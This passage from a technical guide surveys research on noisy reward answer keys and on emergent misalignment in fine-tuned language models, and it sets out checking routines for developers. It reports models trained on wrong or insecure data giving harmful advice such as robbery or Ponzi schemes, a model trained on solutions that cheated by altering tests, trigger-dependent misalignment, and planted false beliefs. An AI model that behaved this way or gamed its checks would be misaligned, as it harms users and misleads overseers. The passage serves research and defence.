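The average of *J* over all questions is positive when *η* is below 1/(1 + *c*), the same limit as for greedy decoding after supervised fine-tuning. But *J* is 1 for questions with the right stored answer and −*c* for those with a wrong one, so the student can improve on questions with wrong stored answers only if what it learns from the other questions carries over.

Yang and colleagues found that what the student learns from questions with correct stored answers carries over at first to questions with wrong ones. With half the stored answers wrong, accuracy on both groups rose together early in training, and then the group with wrong answers fell behind. To correct stored answers, they replace each one with the student's most common answer if that answer stays the same and makes up a growing share of responses. With half the answers wrong but inactive, this raised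 the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. Like other checks based on agreement, this method can't correct an error that the student makes consistently.

### Training on answers confirmed to be wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in March 2026, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang studied four kinds of faulty reward:

- wrong stored answers that a model had written
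- random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as stored answers
- a reward for any response with its answer in the required box, right or wrong
- human errors in a real dataset

The model-written answers came from a collection that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used in *Spurious Rewards* to show that wrong answers can still improve a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote them, and an automatic check marked them wrong. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the check failed to recognize the key's answer in a different format.

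They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and removed any supposedly wrong answer that a program or a GPT-5 judge could match to the list. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. If the true rate were 16.4%, finding 8 right answers in 20 would be unlikely, so the pipeline may have missed some right answers. However, the final manual check of 100 examples found no errors.

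Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. The model scored lower than when trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on problems from the American contests AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for using the box. When the stored answers were random numbers, it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. The theory predicts a decline here, since correct responses almost never earn a reward and incorrect ones occasionally do.

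The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%, so even a small share did harm. These errors were active by design, because the student had written them. It already tended to give the wrong answers, so its average reward was 149% higher with them than with the right ones. A teacher that makes different mistakes from the student might do less damage.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO. Some change how the loss averages over tokens or how far one update can move the model, and some skip groups in which every response earns the same reward. With half the answers wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers. One of them, PGFC, corrects the rewards for a known error rate. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, but it assumes that errors occur independently, and they don't when a stored answer is wrong.

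To study real errors, the researchers took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) they found faulty. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions, rewarding queries that returned the same result as the stored query. Training on the original version made models 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a separately corrected test set than training on the corrected version. People, not models, had made these errors, but this is the most useful result for a developer because it compares ordinary data before and after correction.

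### Why earlier studies found more tolerance

Shao and colleagues had trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip for each response) | 21.4 |
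| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with no questions reversed and 72.0% with 40% reversed, but training collapsed at 50%. These results fit the theory, since *J* is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. However, reversal rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a wrong stored answer rewards only responses that match it. The published curves also cover only 150 training steps, enough to go through about a third of the 57,000 problems, so the student probably trained on few questions more than once.

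Some of the "wrong" answers used by Shao and colleagues were correct, which explains part of their result. Training with the wrong answers came within five points of training with correct ones, but the gap was nine points after Zhu and Kang cleaned the data. So the leftover correct answers account for perhaps four points of the 24-point gain, and most of the gain needs another explanation.

Much of the gain probably comes from skills the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the faulty rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should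 at least beat the gains from putting a few worked examples in the prompt. This comparison is especially important when the starting score is low.

Shao and colleagues also give reasons why a wrong answer can be informative. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so matching them takes reasoning that is mostly sound, and a response has to state a clear final answer to match any stored answer. Lv and colleagues make a similar argument about reasoning habits. They rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers, and the student reached 70.2% before its responses grew too long and its score fell.

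The gains from coin-flip rewards are harder to explain. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping favours habits that are already common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping makes a model more confident but doesn't explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's earlier training.

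Leakage can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier and a later version of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, using the same responses and the same random rewards for both. With one of two sets of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the result depended on what the model had already learned. Random rewards were also unreliable. With the other set, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs but gained only 4.5 points on average.

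None of this justifies accepting a faulty answer key. In the original experiments, the faulty rewards that helped Qwen models mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored clearly higher on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, when the rewards were based on correct answers. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that gains from faulty rewards may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

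### Checking an answer key before training

A developer can start by having human reviewers solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the stored answers. The sample should include enough hard questions, where both teacher and student are more likely to be wrong. Reviewers should flag any question that has several valid answers or leaves out information, so the developer can store every valid answer or drop the question.

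The verifier needs its own test. People can label a few hundred of the student's responses as right or wrong, and the developer can compare these labels with the rewards to estimate δFP, δFN and *J*. The labels must not rely on the stored answers, because a wrong stored answer would make an incorrect reward look correct. It is best to calculate the rates separately for each kind of task, because *J* can be negative for one kind even when the average is positive. It is also best to repeat the test during training, as the student's responses change.

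Sampling the student several times on every question helps to find active errors. If most responses agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, either the student has a consistent misconception or the stored answer is wrong, so someone should check. Stored answers that appear in only a few responses should also be checked, because GRPO would reinforce those responses strongly. If the stored answer never appears, it may be wrong or the question may be too hard, and the student learns nothing from the question until it can produce that answer. This method misses errors that the teacher and student share, so a person or a model from another family should also answer some of the questions on which the two agree.

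The developer can then check whether the stored answers help by briefly training one student with them and another with a reward only for the required format, and testing both on problems with trusted answers. If the first student is no better, the stored answers may be contributing little beyond practice in the format. Repeating the comparison with a student from a different model family guards against results peculiar to Qwen models. Where possible, the developer should also correct a few hundred stored answers and train on both versions, as Zhu and Kang did with BIRD, because only that comparison measures how much the remaining errors reduce the student's performance.

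## Checking the trained model for changes beyond the task

The tests so far measure how well a student model does the tasks it trained on. Training on wrong outputs can also change its answers on subjects outside the dataset, and a developer has to check for this separately.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions advice to users to electrocute themselves and to use violence to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Here, "misaligned" describes a model that behaves harmfully or deceptively, not a training pair whose output doesn't fit its instruction. Domingues and colleagues count a change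 as emergent misalignment only if it appears on prompts and in content outside the training subject and is not merely a loss of ability.

Ordinary wrong answers can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts designed to bring out harmful responses. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while the correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.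 Rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect, so a model doesn't need wrong text to copy.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted the features that had risen most. One of these responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. Because these characters are more likely to give bad advice, strengthening the feature reduces the loss on wrong answers but also brings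 out the characters' other habits.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In their experiments, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

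### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only once 75% of the code data was insecure. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was wrong or insecure, although the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning for developers who can access a model's internals.

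Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. A model judge then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions on the same subject. The table gives the share of answers the judge rated poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong answers.

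| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

The paper reports that when 10% of the data was wrong, the share of answers rated excellent fell from 89% to 16% in finance, 92% to 42% in health and 78% to 9% in law, but only from 24% to 20% in code. It concludes that performance and safety drop dramatically with just 10% wrong data, though its figures show no dramatic rise in bad answers at that level.

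Even this fall may have little to do with wrong answers. In finance, the excellent share was 16% with a tenth of the data wrong, 14% with a quarter wrong and 17% with half wrong. If errors were the cause, the share should have kept falling as they increased. The style or length of the training answers is a more likely explanation, but the results can't confirm it because the study included no model trained only on correct answers. Its graphs use the untuned GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data.

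Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones at moderate rates. With 75% of the training answers wrong, 6% of the model's finance answers were poor or dangerous after training on subtle errors, compared with 58% after obvious ones. When nearly all the data was wrong, subtle errors did more damage to behaviour outside the subject. At 90%, the judge called 39% of the finance model's answers to general questions "evil" after subtle errors and 23% after obvious ones.

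In finance and law, this rate was zero as long as at least half the training answers were correct. The code models never gave an "evil" answer. The health table repeats the finance figures, apparently by mistake. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Ouyang and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0, which can hide rare harmful answers, and some of the subject tests had only about 50 questions.

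They advise against fine-tuning unless the data is certain to be good. This makes sense for a strong model in a subject it has already mastered, since GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to at least 96% of the questions before training and had little to gain. The advice applies poorly to *OpenCodeReasoning*, where training on incorrect solutions worked at least as well as training on correct ones, because the student model still had much to learn and the failed attempts contained useful reasoning that confident false advice lacks.

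Diluting bad data can also hide its effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5%. In another experiment, a fifth of the data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was harmless recipes for other dishes. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip.

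### Deliberate and accidental errors

In nearly all these experiments, a model wrote the bad answers on request. The mismatches in a chained pipeline mostly arise when a teacher answers incorrectly without being asked to, or has nothing to base an answer on. Training on these two kinds of bad answer may not affect a student in the same way.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that the severity of errors in the training data strongly affects how misaligned a model becomes. They collected wrong answers to harmless questions on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then had a model rewrite each one three times to make it worse. Another model rated the results, and the researchers divided them into five levels, from mostly correct solutions to nonsense. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest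 mathematics errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model preferred the correct answer to the one in the training data, the more misaligned it became after training.

By this measure, Alpaca's incorrect mean of 6.4, which came from a sound method, should carry little risk. Reversed labels on easy questions and outputs that belong to other pairs are more worrying, because the student model can often detect the errors. These judgments need caution because even the mildest errors in this experiment were deliberate. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones, although their grader classed absurd answers as incoherent, which may have lowered the count for obvious errors.

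Wang and colleagues also tested data with errors that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human answers to mathematics questions, and on 1,876 human question-answer pairs with other faults, such as a reference to a graph the model couldn't see. Some models gave misaligned answers, but these came with garbled text, and good human data had nearly the same effect. Among models with few incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset. Activation of the toxic persona feature hardly rose. This is the closest test of accidental mismatch so far, and its results are reassuring, but the outputs were written by people rather than by chains of models.

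The difference between human and synthetic text may itself matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activate features linked to misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. They made two kinds of training pair from the highest-ranked pages. In one, made by instruction backtranslation, the output was the human text with web clutter removed. In the other, a model wrote a new instruction and response, using the page only as inspiration. The table shows the highest rates for Gemma 3 27B after training on 1,000 pairs, with its result on deliberately harmful medical advice for comparison.

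| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human text from the selected pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New pairs based on the selected pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Several controls support the result. New pairs based on randomly chosen pages produced misalignment in only 4.0% of answers, so the content of the selected pages contributed. Human text gave similar results whether it came from random or selected pages. New pairs based on pages chosen for Gemma 3 also worked on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, which gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time. Each rate comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so the margin of error is about four percentage points at a rate of 10%.

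The gap could come from either the form of the pairs or their wording, because a model wrote the new responses as direct replies to instructions, whereas the human-written pages kept their own structure. The pages also weren't wrong answers, so the study doesn't estimate the risk from mismatches. Its results suggest that, in chains that start from web text, having a model rewrite dubious pages as instructions and responses could cause more harm than leaving the original text in place.

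The effect also varies widely between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training text can change the outcome. Finding no misalignment in one student therefore doesn't show that the dataset is safe for another.

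### A checking routine

The routine compares the finished student with the same model before fine-tuning and with a control, a second student trained on the same instructions with verified outputs. If verifying every output is impractical, both students can train on the same sample of a few thousand instructions, one with the chain's outputs and the other with corrected outputs.

**Accuracy where the mismatch rate is high.** The developer tests the student and the control on new questions from the task types with the highest and lowest mismatch rates in the audit. If their accuracy differs only on the high-mismatch types, that suggests wrong outputs caused the difference. The developer also reads the wrong answers to see whether they share a pattern.

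Training pairs with underspecified inputs may have taught the student to make up missing information. To test this, the developer removes something essential from complete requests, such as the article to summarise or the date of a flight, then counts how often the student asks for it, refuses or invents it. The test should also include the complete requests, because a student can learn to ask for details it already has.

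Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on a GPT-4o trained on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated, for example by altering the tests or hardcoding the expected results. Their questions required a tool the model lacked or concerned events after its training data ended. The model scored 0% on the 44 misalignment prompts, but it made up answers to these questions more often than a GPT-4o trained on honest solutions. Training on outputs that only appear to complete the task can therefore also lead a model to make up answers.

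The developer collects several hundred questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The developer then asks the student each question twice, once as an open question and once as multiple choice, and records the probability the student gives each option. In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, students gave wrong open answers while their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct ones. Misalignment grew along with this conflict, which may also explain why a student in Cho's study scored below chance on a knowledge test.

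Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 recent news events, using training examples from two sources. One was a model instructed to assert the false version, and the other was a model given a coherent story in which that version was true. Training on the story-based examples made the false version displace the true one more thoroughly, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Low misalignment therefore doesn't show that the trained model's facts are right. Filtering for harmful content didn't help either, since Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false datasets.

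**Behaviour outside the subject.** Many studies use only the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made popular, and these miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues tested 13 datasets on eight models with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

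where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows it. One dataset of wrong mathematics scored zero on the usual eight questions, but its Δ for deception was 0.31. If half the answers were deceptive before training, that would raise the share to about 65%.

Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, the developer should also ask some questions that match the format and subject of the most suspect part of the dataset. Sampling several answers to each question helps reveal rare behaviour. Even if none of 240 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or higher if answers to the same question tend to be alike. Scoring coherence separately keeps garbled answers from being counted as misaligned.

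The table lists the most likely fault for each sign. The links between missing information and its signs are inferences from how supervised fine-tuning works, and nobody appears to have tested them directly on chained data.

| Sign in the student but not in the control | Likeliest fault in the data |
|---|---|
| The same error recurs on one type of task | Systematic wrong outputs, such as reversed labels |
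| Scattered errors on types with a high mismatch rate | Random mistakes by the teacher |
| It invents missing details | Incomplete requests with made-up outputs, or outputs that fake success |
| It asks for details it already has | Needless refusals or questions by the teacher |
| Open answers are wrong, but multiple-choice probabilities are right | Outputs that contradict what the student knew |
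| Both are wrong and match a training output | A false answer that the data repeats consistently |
| Coherent but harmful answers on many subjects | Badly wrong or harmful outputs |
| Harmful answers only in one format or subject | Such outputs in that part of the data |
| Garbled answers | Malformed outputs, or text very unlike the student's own |

If the control shows the same change, the cause is more likely to be the instructions, the training settings or fine-tuning itself.

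Tracing a sign of wider change to individual training pairs is harder. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly each example in a set of wrong career advice pushed a model towards misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate only from about 45% to 40%, while removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to produce the whole effect. Deleting the worst few pairs will rarely be enough, so a developer should correct or remove every pair with the same kind of fault.

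The next step is to retrain from the original model and repeat the tests. Further training on good data is quicker, but it can look just as effective while leaving some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 150 examples of secure code to reduce misalignment from insecure code to 0.1% on their prompts, but Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still become misaligned in response to code-related cues after 10,000 good examples. If retraining has to wait, an earlier checkpoint may be usable until then. In five of the seven affected training runs that Schreiber and Goldstein examined, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment.
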